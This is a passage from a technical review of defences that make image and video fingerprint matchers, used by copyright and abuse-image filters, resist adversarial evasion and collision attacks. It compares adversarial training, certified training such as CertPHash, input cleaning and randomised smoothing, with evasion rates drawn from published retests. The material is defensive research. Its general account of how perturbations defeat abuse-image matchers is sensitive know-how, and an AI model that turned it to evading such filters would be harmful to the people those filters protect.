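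Doubling the training limit from 4/255 to 8/255 hardly improved recall under attack and slightly reduced recall without an attack. The model trained at 8/255 also began to overfit after seven passes through the data, meaning its resistance to attacks on new pictures declined as training continued.

Some of the remaining losses come from the search method. Comparing every query with two million fingerprints is slow, so Li and colleagues used an index that compresses the fingerprints and searches only part of the database. When they repeated the test with a full search, the share of attacked edited pictures found by the model trained at 4/255 rose from 85.1% to 93.4%. Without an attack, the full search added 4.5 points, so the index caused about twice as large a loss under attack. A platform with a large database can't avoid such shortcuts, and an experiment with a small database would not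 show the losses they cause.

Many platforms store fingerprints as bits because they are compact and quick to compare. One version of the network, also trained at 4/255, used an extra loss term to push its numbers towards values that convert cleanly to bits. It found 76.4% of the attacked edited pictures, about 9 percentage points fewer than the version with ordinary numbers. Of the pictures with both edits and distortions, it found 56.3%, compared with 69.7% for the version with ordinary numbers.

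The task a network learns during adversarial training also matters. Li and colleagues took a network that other researchers had adversarially trained, also at 4/255, to classify photographs, and used its internal features as fingerprints. With a full search, it found 30.3% of distorted copies under attack, compared with 90.5% for the network trained on fingerprints. The two networks had also learned from different pictures, which may explain part of the gap.

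Adversarial training took 72.8 hours on two graphics processors, compared with 34.3 hours for ordinary training. It took about twice as long, rather than the expected four times, because the adversarial program kept the processors busier. Shortening the search for adversarial examples to one step would have saved more time, but it made training unstable. The network may then learn to resist the one-step search but remain vulnerable to a longer one, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Two or three steps were enough to prevent this.

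### Larger perturbations and visible noise

In a smaller test with only 500 distractors, Li and colleagues attacked distorted copies with perturbations larger than any used in training.

| Largest perturbation in training | Recall without attack | At 16/255 | At 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 99.6% | 38.8% | 2.8% |
| 4/255 | 98.4% | 50.6% | 9.8% |
| 8/255 | 97.8% | 60.0% | 15.4% |

Training at 8/255 does help in this test, although it seemed pointless in the main one. But even the best model missed two fifths of the copies at 16/255 and nearly all of them at 32/255, even though this test had far fewer wrong pictures that could be mistaken for the right one.

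Li and colleagues restricted their main test to imperceptible changes, leaving out stickers and other conspicuous alterations, because someone who spreads a doctored news photograph doesn't want readers to notice anything odd. People who upload a pirated film or an abuse image may not care about visible noise as long as the content remains recognisable, as the songs did in the Content ID tests. The results at 16/255 and 32/255 may therefore be as relevant to copyright and abuse detection as the headline figure.

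The models also withstood perturbations limited by the l2 norm, a type not used in their training. At a norm of 5, all three detected 83–84% of the copies, while the earlier model detected none. This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild, because changing every colour value by 8/255 in a 224 × 224 pixel image, the size the network processes, gives an l2 norm of about 12.

### Telling copies from edited pictures

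Adversarial training worked less well on OSCAR-Net, an earlier network by Nguyen and colleagues with a different aim. OSCAR-Net is meant to match ordinary copies of a picture but not edited versions, so that a doctored photograph is not shown with the original's credentials. The attacker tries to make an edited version match.

At a perturbation of 8/255, the undefended OSCAR-Net correctly refused to match 23% of the edited pictures to their originals. After training at 8/255, it refused 66%. But its recall on unattacked copies with ordinary distortions fell from 66% to 38%, and versions trained with smaller perturbations reached only 40% and 43%. This lower recall may explain part of the improvement, because a network that finds fewer originals overall will also find fewer originals of edited pictures. Li and colleagues attacked only the edited pictures in these tests, so the results don't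 show whether the training makes OSCAR-Net harder to evade with a plain copy.

The results probably differ from the main experiment because OSCAR-Net's goals conflict. The main model treats both distorted and edited versions as copies, so resisting small changes helps it with both. OSCAR-Net has to ignore compression and rotation but react to an altered face, and training it to resist attacks on edited pictures seems to make it more sensitive to harmless changes too.

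Another way to handle edits is to match all versions of a picture first, then compare the upload with its match. Black and colleagues' comparator decides whether the upload and the best match from the database are the same picture, the same picture with edits, or different pictures, and marks where any edits are. Li and colleagues trained the comparator adversarially, this time perturbing only the upload because the database contains clean originals.

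They scored its decisions by average precision, which measures how well a program separates the categories and is 100% when the separation is perfect. Under attack at 8/255, average precision rose from 0.6% to 90.7%. Without an attack, it fell by only 0.9 points, to 95.5%. The maps of edited areas improved less. Their overlap with the true areas rose from 5.1% to 44.9% under attack, compared with 58.1% for the undefended comparator on clean pictures.

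A comparator like this could also help a copyright filter, since it can reject wrong matches from the fingerprint search. But the researchers tested the search and the comparator separately. An attacker who knows both could look for one perturbation that fools either of them, and the separate scores don't measure how often this would work.

### Adapting an existing network

Singhi and colleagues developed DINOHash to trace AI-generated pictures. It starts from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that already tolerates cropping and colour changes well. It reduces the network's output to 96 numbers and keeps only their signs as a 96-bit hash. A workshop paper, *DINOHash*, announced its release as free software.

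After their first loss had collapsed, Singhi and colleagues used the original network as an anchor. They kept an unchanged copy of it and trained the new version to give an attacked picture the hash that the old version gives the clean picture. Because the old hashes differ from picture to picture, the new ones can't all become the same. The full loss is

CE(new hash of the attacked picture, old hash of the clean picture) + 500 × CE(new hash of the clean picture, old hash of the clean picture),

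where CE, the cross-entropy, measures how far the predicted bits are from the target bits. The researchers found that the second term sped up training. They ran 20,000 batches of 256 AI-generated pictures, with a ten-step inner search at 8/255. An anchor of this kind might let a platform keep its existing hashes when it upgrades the network, though that would need testing.

Under a white-box attack, DINOHash scored 62.0% at 4/255 and 64.8% at 8/255, while NeuralHash scored 0.1% and 0.0%. Singhi and colleagues call this figure "performance" without defining it, and its two most likely meanings lead to very different conclusions. If it is the share of pictures that still matched, the training protected nearly two thirds of them, though the researchers do not state the matching threshold. If it is the share of hash bits that stayed the same, only about 62 of the 96 bits were unchanged at 8/255.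 Two unrelated pictures agree on 48 bits on average, and about 0.3% of unrelated pairs would agree on 62 or more by chance. A matcher that accepted 62 matching bits would therefore produce thousands of false matches for every upload checked against a database of a million pictures.

The scores also rise with the perturbation size. Worst-case scores can't do this, because an attacker allowed a perturbation of 8/255 can always use one of 4/255. The difference may be chance, or the attack at 8/255 may not have found the best perturbation. Either way, the figures are weak evidence of robustness. When Sun and colleagues retested DINOHash with larger perturbations, every white-box attack succeeded.

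Singhi and colleagues argue that hashes are naturally harder to attack than classifiers. To fool a classifier with 1,000 categories, an attacker only has to change which category scores highest, but to defeat a 1,000-bit hash they would have to change at least 500 bits. In their tests, attacks succeeded less often against longer hashes. However, changing 500 bits would make the picture look completely unrelated to the original, and an evader only has to change enough bits to miss the match threshold.

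Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used a similar anchor to train CLIP, a network that learns from pictures with captions. They tested it on sexual images, using 1,500 reference pictures labelled explicit, safe or in between. Each new picture received the label of the most similar reference. The system compares fingerprints, as content matching does, but like a content classifier it doesn't need a copy of the uploaded picture. The attacker knew the network but not the reference pictures.

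Without an attack, ordinary CLIP and adversarially trained CLIP both recognised about 92% of explicit pictures. When the attacker perturbed the pictures by up to 8/255, the ordinary version recognised 4.2% and the trained version 75.0%, even though the training had used perturbations of only 4/255. The defence was weaker against attackers trying to make safe pictures look explicit. The trained version labelled 34% of those pictures as explicit, compared with 89% for the ordinary one.

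These results deserve more confidence than the DINOHash figures because Croce and colleagues checked their attack more thoroughly. Adversarial training sometimes distorts the gradient so that an attack fails to find perturbations that would succeed. In tests of how well the trained networks judge similarity, they found that a large enough perturbation always succeeded, that longer searches added little, and that a black-box attack, which does not use gradients, did no better. These findings are what we would expect if the networks really were more robust.

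The training also brought CLIP's judgements of similarity closer to those of people. When one version of CLIP had to choose which of two pictures was more like a third, its choice matched people's 87.2% of the time before the training and 90.6% afterwards. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training makes networks rely less on fine patterns that people don't notice and more on features such as shape. That would fit the small gain on edited pictures in *ARIA*. However, the training made CLIP less accurate at ordinary photo classification.

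Relying on shapes may weaken privacy. Li and colleagues and Croce and colleagues both reconstructed pictures from their fingerprints. Ordinary networks produced meaningless patterns, but adversarially trained ones produced recognisable shapes or scenes. Both groups consider this an advantage because it shows what the network responds to. But Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, warn that a fingerprint that can be turned back into a picture reveals the content to anyone who reads it. That would be a serious drawback for shared lists of abuse-image hashes.

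### Thresholds and databases of billions

*ARIA* measured recall using searches in which the original was always in the database, and counted a search as successful if the original ranked first, however low its similarity. Most uploads to a copyright or abuse filter have no original in the database, so the filter also has to set a minimum similarity for a match. The original can rank first for an attacked copy and still fall below that threshold, so a filter built on the same network would probably catch fewer than 85.1% of the attacked pictures.

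Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how much a strict threshold reduces detection when nobody is trying to evade it. They tested 21 image fingerprinting methods on up to 98,985 pictures, setting the thresholds so that about one comparison in ten million gave a false match. At those thresholds, the best copy detector recognised 75.5% of the altered pictures, and DINOv2, the network behind DINOHash, recognised 65.0%. Most of the false matches came from near-identical pictures in a product catalogue. General-purpose networks such as DINOv2 are particularly prone to such errors because they represent what a picture shows and may match different photographs of the same object.

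A matcher that makes one false match in ten million comparisons would produce about 100 false matches for every upload checked against a database of a billion items. To flag only one innocent upload in 10,000, it would need a false-match rate of about one in ten trillion. Researchers would have to compare every pair among about 4.5 million unrelated pictures to expect a single false match at that rate.

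Singhi and colleagues calculated DINOHash's false-match rate instead of measuring it, by assuming that its 96 bits behave like independent coin tosses. They made the bits uncorrelated across their training pictures, but the bits may still be correlated within a group of similar pictures, as NeuralHash's collisions between faces showed.

A strict threshold also makes evasion easier. None of the experiments described here measured how many attacked copies an adversarially trained matcher still catches at a false-match rate suited to billions of references, as a large platform would need. They show that the training can increase the perturbation needed to break the fingerprint from almost nothing to roughly the size used in training, but not how much of that gain remains under a strict threshold.

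### Video

Nobody appears to have published a test of an adversarially trained video copy matcher, but adversarial training could in principle carry over from images because many video matchers fingerprint individual frames. For example, vPDQ compares two clips by the share of frames whose PDQ hashes are close. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, the best systems for finding copied segments in a 2023 competition combined learned frame fingerprints with a method for aligning them in time. An operator could replace the frame fingerprint in such a system with an adversarially trained one.

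Experiments on still images don't capture how the attacker's task would change with video. If a matcher needs only some of the frames to agree, the attacker has to spoil most of them, which favours the defender. But the attacker can also speed up the video, cut it or drop frames without changing any pixel values, and training against small pixel changes doesn't protect against that.

Research on video copies has concentrated on these changes in time. *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection* (2025) chooses frames by the video's content instead of taking one every second. Changing the playback speed had lowered the score of an earlier, successful method by 7%, but did not affect the new method's score. The new method also needed 1.4 to 5.8 times fewer frames, ran twice as fast, and scored within 1% of the earlier method on the standard test. The changes in time are ordinary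 distortions, although the paper calls them attacks. The results show that a better choice of frames can solve a problem that adversarial training would not address.

Adversarial training has been applied to networks that classify videos, for example in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022) and *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025). Speed is a central concern in the 2025 paper, since the inner search has to process many frames for every example. These networks recognise what happens in a clip, such as a type of sport, so good results on that task would not show that a matcher can still find one particular film among millions.

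*USAD* (2026) tries to detect attacked videos instead of resisting them. It runs a statistical test on 40 frames from each clip, and in an experiment with clips of human actions it detected 81.5% of the successful attacks with no false alarms. The method works because an attack usually leaves traces in many frames, which are easier to detect together than in a single frame. But the test compares the suspect frames with clean frames from the same category of action, and a copyright filter would first have to find suitable clean frames for an unknown upload. If the filter could reliably find the original film, it would already have identified the upload without the test.

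## Mathematical guarantees from certified training

The gradient search used in adversarial training can miss the worst perturbation. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example from a small neural network that read handwritten digits and seemed robust. They let every pixel in an image of an eight change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, and ran a 200-step gradient search from each of ten random starting points. The network still read the worst image from this search as an eight, but an exhaustive search found an image within the same limit that the network read as a two.

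A certificate rules out such surprises. Suppose L* is the largest loss that any permitted change to a picture can cause. An attack tries particular changes, so the loss it finds can't be higher than L*. A certificate instead calculates a limit that no loss can exceed:

loss found by an attack ≤ L* ≤ certified limit.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses this inequality to compare two ways of training. Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side, which may leave L* high, whereas certified training lowers the right-hand side, which L* cannot exceed. Some programs can calculate L* exactly, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so certified training relies on an overestimate that is quick to compute.

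For a matcher, the certificate gives an upper limit on the distance between two fingerprints. If that limit is within the match threshold, no permitted change to the upload can stop it from matching.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest overestimate comes from interval bound propagation. Instead of passing one value for each pixel through the network, the program passes a range, from the lowest to the highest value the attacker could choose. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, the program calculates the middle m and the half-width r of each output range as

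new m = W·m + b and new r = |W|·r,

where |W| stands for the weights without their minus signs. Between layers, many networks replace negative values with zero, a step called ReLU, and the program does the same to both ends of each range.

In this invented example, a picture has only two pixels, a and b, and the attacker may change each pixel's value by up to 1.

| Quantity | Value for the clean picture | Range under attack |
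|---|---|---|
| Pixel a | 10 | 9 to 11 |
| Pixel b | 6 | 5 to 7 |
| u = 2a − b | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| v = a − 2b, or 0 if negative | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| w = u − 3v | 14 | 8 to 17 |

The half-width for u is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so u lies between 11 and 17. For v, the layer gives a range from −5 to 1, which ReLU reduces to 0 to 1. Suppose the fingerprint is the pair (u, v), and two fingerprints match if their differences add up to at most 5. Since u can move by at most 3 and v by at most 1, the total difference can't exceed 4. This proves that the fingerprints match, without running an attack.

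Now suppose the network has another layer and uses w as its fingerprint. The calculated range allows w to fall from 14 to 8, a change of 6, so the program can't certify the match, even though no permitted change moves w by more than 3. The range reaches 8 only by combining the lowest u with the highest v, which can't occur together because u is lowest when b is 7 and v is highest when b is 5. Interval bound propagation doesn't track how u and v depend on each other, and the resulting overestimate tends to grow from layer to layer.

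More careful methods keep track of some of the connections. One is convex relaxation, which encloses the possible outputs with sloping lines instead of a box. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, reports that convex relaxation usually gives tighter limits than interval bounds but works for fewer kinds of network.

Gowal and colleagues found that interval bounds can be very loose for an ordinary network, but that training against them changes the weights until the bounds become tight. They started with a permitted change of zero and raised it slowly, because training was otherwise unstable. Calculating the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Training with tighter bounds has consistently given worse results, which research cited by Melis and colleagues attributes to a loss that is harder to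 minimise. The best current methods train on a mixture of adversarial examples and interval bounds.

Certified training often makes a network less accurate on unaltered pictures, and early certificates covered few pictures. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified correct answers for 32% of small photographs in ten categories when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 of its range. For photographs of 64 × 64 pixels in 1,000 categories, they certified 6% with changes of up to 1/255, compared with 0.1% accuracy from guessing. Later methods have improved the balance between accuracy and certification, but Melis and colleagues still describe lost accuracy as a common drawback.

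### How CertPHash trains a fingerprint

Yang and colleagues brought certified training to image matching in 2025 with CertPHash. They train a neural network to imitate an existing hash, using the hashes that PhotoDNA or PDQ gives the training pictures as the correct answers. The network then replaces the original hash. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_evasion + λ·L_collision + μ·L_func.

The evasion term is an upper limit on how far the worst permitted change can move a picture's hash from the correct hash, measured as the sum of the differences between the numbers in the two hashes. The program also applies up to two random distortions, such as rotation or compression, to about half of the training pictures, so this term includes data augmentation.

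The collision term applies to pairs of different pictures. For each pair, the program calculates a lower limit on the distance between the two hashes when an attacker tries to bring them closer. If this limit is below the match threshold, the program adds the shortfall as a penalty. When Yang and colleagues left the term out, the network produced many false matches.

The functionality term keeps the calculated ranges inside the network from widening early in training, and balances the neurons that ReLU sets to zero against those it leaves unchanged. Its weight μ falls to zero as the permitted change grows to full size during training. Without the functionality term, the trained network recognised far fewer flipped and cropped copies.

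Certified training took about five times as long as ordinary training on photographs, and slightly less time than adversarial training. Once trained, the network computes hashes as quickly as an ordinary network of the same size.

### Checking the finished network

After training, a program checks for evasion by calculating the range of possible hashes from the range of permitted pictures, then comparing the greatest possible distance with the match threshold. For the PhotoDNA version, Yang and colleagues set the threshold at 1,800, which is an average difference of 12.5 across 144 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 255.

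The test used 10,000 everyday photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The table gives the share of photographs for which the program could prove that no change up to the stated size would prevent a match. Its last column shows how often a real attack evaded the same networks. The attacker had white-box access, up to 100 search steps and an l2 budget of about 3.7.

| Training | Certified at 1/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | Evaded by the attack |
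|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.4% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| Adversarial, at 8/255 | 99.96% | 40.7% | 0.01% | 68.8% |
| Certified, at 1/255 | 100% | 93.9% | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Certified, at 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |

The fully trained version has a certificate for every photograph at 8/255 (8 grey levels), while the adversarially trained network has one for only one photograph in 10,000. A separate version trained on explicit pictures and celebrity portraits has a certificate for all 6,000 explicit test pictures at the same limit. The attack that got 1% of photographs past the fully trained version changed some pixel values by about 9 grey levels, just over the certified limit, so its success is consistent with the certificates.

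These rates are far higher than those for classifiers, because a hash can change considerably before it misses a match threshold, whereas a classifier's decision changes as soon as another category scores higher. Even the network with no defence was certified for 97.4% of the photographs at 1/255, the smallest certified size, so a high rate at that size is not much of an achievement.

The collision check works backwards from hashes to pictures. For each picture, the program takes all the hashes that would match the picture's own and calculates a region that must contain every nearby picture that could produce any of them. If the regions for two different pictures don't overlap, the program certifies the pair against collision.

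This calculation is so demanding that Yang and colleagues could run it only on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, with a four-layer network imitating PDQ. They certified 95.4% at a threshold of 90 differing bits, compared with none for the adversarially trained network. The calculation covered only pictures within 96 grey levels of each digit at every pixel. A completely different picture with the same hash could lie outside that range, and this kind of collision is the most likely to affect an innocent uploader.

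For photographs, the evidence on deliberate collisions comes only from attacks. With changes of l2 size about 10, attackers forced a match for 18.7% of pictures with the certified network and 21.7% with the adversarially trained one. Certified training therefore protected only slightly better against collisions in this test, though it made a large difference to evasion.

### Robust networks without a certificate

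A missing certificate can mean that a harmful change exists, or only that the calculated range is too wide, as it was for w in the example. The adversarially trained network's 0.01% therefore does not mean that an attacker could evade it with the other 99.99% of photographs.

The gap was large on handwritten digits. The adversarially trained network withstood about 80% of attacks with an l2 size of 2.3, but the program could not certify a single digit against changes of 8 grey levels to every pixel, which have an l2 size of only 0.9. Most of those digits were probably safe, since much larger attacks had failed on them, but adversarial training had done nothing to keep the ranges narrow.

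The evasion rates of 68.8% and 1.0% are therefore a fairer comparison of the two defences than the certified rates of 0.01% and 100%. But the evasion rates depend on how good one attack is, while the certified 100% holds for any attack that stays within 8 levels.

### What the certified sizes look like

The l-infinity and l2 sizes in these tests are hard to compare without a conversion. A 64 × 64 pixel colour picture has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by one grey level gives an l-infinity size of 1/255 and an l2 size of √12,288 / 255, or about 0.43.

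| Change to a 64 × 64 colour picture | l2 size |
|---|---|
| Rounding every value to the nearest whole level | about 0.13 |
| Largest l2 size that Yang and colleagues certified | 0.2 |
| Every value changed by 1 level | 0.43 |
| Every value changed by 8 levels | 3.5 |
| Attack in their evasion test | 3.7 |
| 100 white pixels painted black | 17 |

The l2 certificate of 0.2 covers only very small changes. A change of that size spread over the whole picture alters each value by less than half a grey level, hardly more than the rounding when a program saves the file. An attacker could instead put the whole change into one colour value of one pixel, which would shift by 51 levels and might show as a slightly discoloured dot.

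The l-infinity certificate of 8/255 is much more useful, because it allows every value to change by up to 8 levels at once. In most photographs, people would see faint grain at most, so the certificate covers many of the perturbations meant to go unnoticed. It also extends to larger uploads if the service shrinks them by averaging neighbouring pixels, since an average can't change by more than the largest change in the values averaged.

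Neither certificate covers a caption, a logo or a crop. Painting over 100 white pixels affects only 2.4% of the picture but changes some pixel values by the full 255 levels. Yang and colleagues tested ordinary distortions separately, measuring how well each hash ranked altered copies above unrelated pictures. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, CertPHash averaged 0.98, PhotoDNA 0.93 and PDQ 0.92.

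### The 2026 retest

Yang and colleagues published their code and trained networks, so others could test them. In 2026, Sun and colleagues attacked eight hashes, including two CertPHash networks, one imitating PhotoDNA and the other PDQ. White-box attacks evaded the PhotoDNA version in 94.2% of attempts and the PDQ version in 94.7%, averaged over three attack sizes.

The retest used much larger pictures, so its l2 sizes need a different conversion. Changing every value by one level gives an l2 size of about 3.5 at 512 × 512 pixels, eight times as much as at 64 × 64. The table compares the tests of the PhotoDNA version.

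| | Yang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Picture size | 64 × 64 | 512 × 512 |
| l2 size of the attack | 3.7 | 40, 90 and 180 |
| Typical change per value, in grey levels | 8.5 | 11.5, 26 and 52 |
| Search | up to 100 steps | 300 steps, three random starts |
| Match threshold | total difference of 1,800 | 20% of hash bits |
| Successful evasion | 1.0% | 82.7%, 100% and 100% |

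The retest does not refute the certificates. Changing every value of a 512 × 512 picture by 8 levels, the most the 8/255 certificate covers, gives an l2 size of 28, so even the weakest attack, at 40, was outside its range. Sun and colleagues also recalculated certificates for small l2 changes. At a size of 0.2, they could certify 98.3% of 300 pairs for the PhotoDNA version, roughly in line with the original results.

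Sun and colleagues measured the visible damage with SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. For the PhotoDNA version, the score fell to 0.62 at the smallest attack size, 0.33 at the middle one and 0.17 at the largest. The results at 90 and 180 therefore matter mainly for uploaders who will accept a badly degraded picture.

The result at 40 is harder to dismiss because the typical change per value was only about a third larger than in the original test, yet the evasion rate rose from 1% to 83%. The longer search and different match threshold may have contributed. The strength of the training could matter even more, but Sun and colleagues do not state which version they tested. In the original test, attacks evaded the version trained at 1/255 in 54.6% of cases, so 83% would be unsurprising if the retest used a weakly trained version. If it used the strongest version,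 protection drops sharply just beyond the certified limit.

Attackers without white-box access, limited to 1,500 queries per picture, never evaded either CertPHash network, even at the largest size, but they evaded NeuralHash in 16% to 61% of attempts. This is encouraging for the PhotoDNA version if the hash is kept on a company's servers. The result means little for the PDQ version, because that hash matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures in the retest.

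### A certificate for a matcher that matches everything

A network that gave every picture the same hash, as DINOHash did in its first training attempt, would get a perfect certificate against evasion. A certified evasion rate is therefore informative only alongside the rate of false matches at the same threshold. Yang and colleagues report almost no false matches for most settings. However, they measured them at whichever threshold best separated copies from unrelated pictures, which may not be the threshold of 1,800 they used for the certificates.

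The difference in thresholds can't explain the PDQ version's poor result, because a looser limit could only have produced more matches. The retest's limit of 20% allows 51 of 256 bits to differ, while Yang and colleagues allowed 90, three times the limit that PDQ's developers recommend.

*RD-PHash*, a 2026 workshop paper by Jiang, Sun and colleagues, provides a likely explanation. They computed hashes for 1,000 photographs and measured the entropy of each bit. Entropy is 1 if the bit is set in half of the photographs and 0 if it is the same in all of them. The average was 1.00 for plain PDQ, 0.50 for CertPHash trained at 2/255 and 0.43 for CertPHash trained at 8/255.

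If a bit equals 1 for a share p of pictures, two unrelated pictures differ at that bit with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most half the bit's entropy. With an average entropy of 0.43, unrelated photographs therefore differ in at most 55 of the 256 bits on average, compared with 128 for plain PDQ. This is close to the retest's limit of 51 bits and far below the 90 bits that Yang and colleagues allowed, so a typical unrelated pair would match at their threshold.

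The network may have been tested on a different kind of picture from those it was trained on. Yang and colleagues published results for the PDQ version only on handwritten digits, and the training data for the copies used in the two retests is not reported. A network trained on white digits against a black background might well give most photographs similar hashes. In that case, the retests are weak evidence about what certified training could do for PDQ on photographs, but they do show that a certificate obtained on one kind of picture is no evidence that the matcher works on another.

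The PDQ version also would have matched any ordinary photograph to the reference, yet a white-box attacker could still alter a copy until it no longer matched. The attack evidently moved the hash in directions that unrelated photographs never did. Loosening a matcher until it accepts every natural image therefore doesn't make it safe from a deliberate attack outside the certified range.

The PhotoDNA version, which did learn from photographs, matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs in the retest. If those matches occurred independently, a database of 100 references would wrongly match nearly every upload. The original threshold might give a lower rate, since differing bits are a poor measure of distance between PhotoDNA hashes. But an operator would need a false-match rate millions of times lower to use such a network with a large database, and no published test of CertPHash comes close to being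 able to measure a rate that low.

The two retests come from overlapping teams, and each paper promotes a competing defence, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. That test would need to report certified evasion, attacks and false matches on photographs, all at one threshold. Like adversarial training, certified training requires an operator to replace its existing hash, whereas randomised smoothing can certify the decisions of a hash already in use.

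## Defences added around an existing matcher

Other defences keep the trained hashing network unchanged, so the operator usually doesn't have to recompute billions of stored hashes. The operator can clean each upload before hashing it, average the decision over many noisy copies of the upload, alter a reference picture before its owner publishes it, or watch for users who probe the system.

### Input cleaning and the history of adaptive attacks

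A cleaning step is meant to remove the perturbation before the file reaches the detector, for example by slightly blurring a picture or reducing its number of colours. It needs no training and can be added to any detector. Researchers have mostly tested it on classifiers. The first results looked excellent because the attacks were not designed to counter the cleaning step.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) examined feature squeezing, which simplifies a picture in several ways and flags it if the classifier's output changes too much. Attacks designed for this defence defeated every version of it with small perturbations. Combinations of weak detectors were hardly stronger than the individual detectors.

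A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). All nine came from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, and each was said to resist white-box attacks. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, which such attacks follow to find changes that fool the classifier. Those changes still existed, and attacks that didn't need the exact gradient could find them. Adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the six cleaned photographs before classifying them, and its accuracy fell to 0%. Defences that relied on randomness did no better, because an attacker can average over the random choices.

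Adversarial training, one of the nine, held up. A network trained this way still classified 47% of small photographs correctly when the attacker could change each value by about 8 levels, consistent with its developers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has used too weak an attack, including a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one and a success rate that stays below 100% even when the attacker may change the picture without limit. Croce and colleagues later ruled out both of these signs for their trained networks.

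By 2020, developers were running adaptive tests on nearly all new defences, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen defences they examined. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues add that some of the techniques may still have merit, but only a strong adaptive test could show it.

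All of these systems were classifiers. Cleaning would probably help a matcher even less, because hashes such as PDQ already shrink and average the picture, so a perturbation that defeats them works despite those steps.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of a picture. Its guarantee holds against every attack that makes a small enough change to the picture, so it does not depend on how strong the test attacks are. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

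Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change must be before the majority can switch. For a detector with only two answers, match and no match, the certified l2 radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the probability that a noisy copy matches, or a safe lower estimate of it. The inverse normal function, Φ⁻¹, converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a share of 0.5, 1 for 0.84 and about 2 for 0.977. If σ is 0.1 and p is 0.9986, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.99, so R is about 0.30.

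The noisy copies are scattered around the picture, so altering the picture shifts them all. In the worst case, every image that fails to match lies in the direction of the shift. The share of matching copies in this example then falls as follows.

| l2 size of the change | Lowest possible share of matches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.86% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% |
| 0.2 | 83.9% |
| 0.299 | 50% |

The proof holds for any detector, including PDQ and large neural networks. But the detector has to work on pictures with noise added. At σ = 0.1, the noise moves a typical colour value by about 25 of its 255 levels, which makes a picture very grainy. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy pictures. Their best certified accuracy on photographs in 1,000 categories was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. An operator that won't retrain its hash needs one that already tolerates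 noise.

The program also can't measure p exactly. If all n noisy copies match, the highest lower bound it can justify for p is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With 5,000 copies and an α of 0.001, this is 0.9986, the value used above. So even a matcher that never failed under noise couldn't be certified for a radius above 0.2993. Using 100,000 copies would raise this limit only to about 0.38, and certifying a radius of 1 at this noise level would take roughly 10²⁴ copies. The practical way to certify a larger radius is to add more noise, which makes the picture harder to recognise.

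### DualShield

Sun and colleagues tested DualShield, their combination of smoothing and hardening, on the eight image hashes they attacked in 2026. DualShield adds fresh noise to both the upload and the reference picture, compares the two hashes, and repeats this thousands of times. It does not change the hash algorithm.

Its certificates match the calculation above almost exactly. The average radius was 0.2993 for seven of the hashes and 0.2987 for NeuralHash. These values are nearly identical because of the 5,000-sample limit, so they can't show which hash is most robust. Practically every noisy pair matched for seven hashes, including the CertPHash version of PDQ, which also matched every unrelated pair.

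A radius of 0.3 is tiny for the 512 × 512 pixel pictures used in these tests, which each have 786,432 colour values. The certificate covers a change of one level to about 5,800 of these values, or of less than a tenth of a level to all of them. Rounding every value to a whole level makes a change of about 1.0, more than three times the certified radius. Even the smallest attacks in the same paper, with an l2 limit of 40, were more than 130 times as large as that radius. The proof does not cover those attacks, so the evidence for DualShield's performance against them is only experimental.

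The second part of the defence, hardening, happens before a picture goes online. A program looks for a small change to the picture, up to 16 levels per colour value, that makes altered copies match more reliably under noise and keeps unrelated pictures from matching. The hardened picture is both published and used as the reference, so anyone who downloads it and tries to alter it starts further from the match threshold.

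The table gives the average success rate of white-box evasion over the eight hashes, with 300 pictures for each hash and attack size.

| l2 size of the attack | No defence | Smoothing only | Smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| 90 | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| 180 | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |
| Average | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |

The averages include the hash that matches everything, which smoothing protected perfectly. Excluding that hash, smoothing alone still let about half of the attacks through. Results varied widely across the other hashes. With both defences, attacks of size 90 evaded SimDINO, another neural-network hash, 32% of the time but never evaded SSCD, a network built for finding copied images.

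Black-box evasion fell from 20.6% to 18.0% with smoothing and to 1.3% with both defences. Nearly all of this improvement therefore came from hardening.

### The costs of smoothing and hardening

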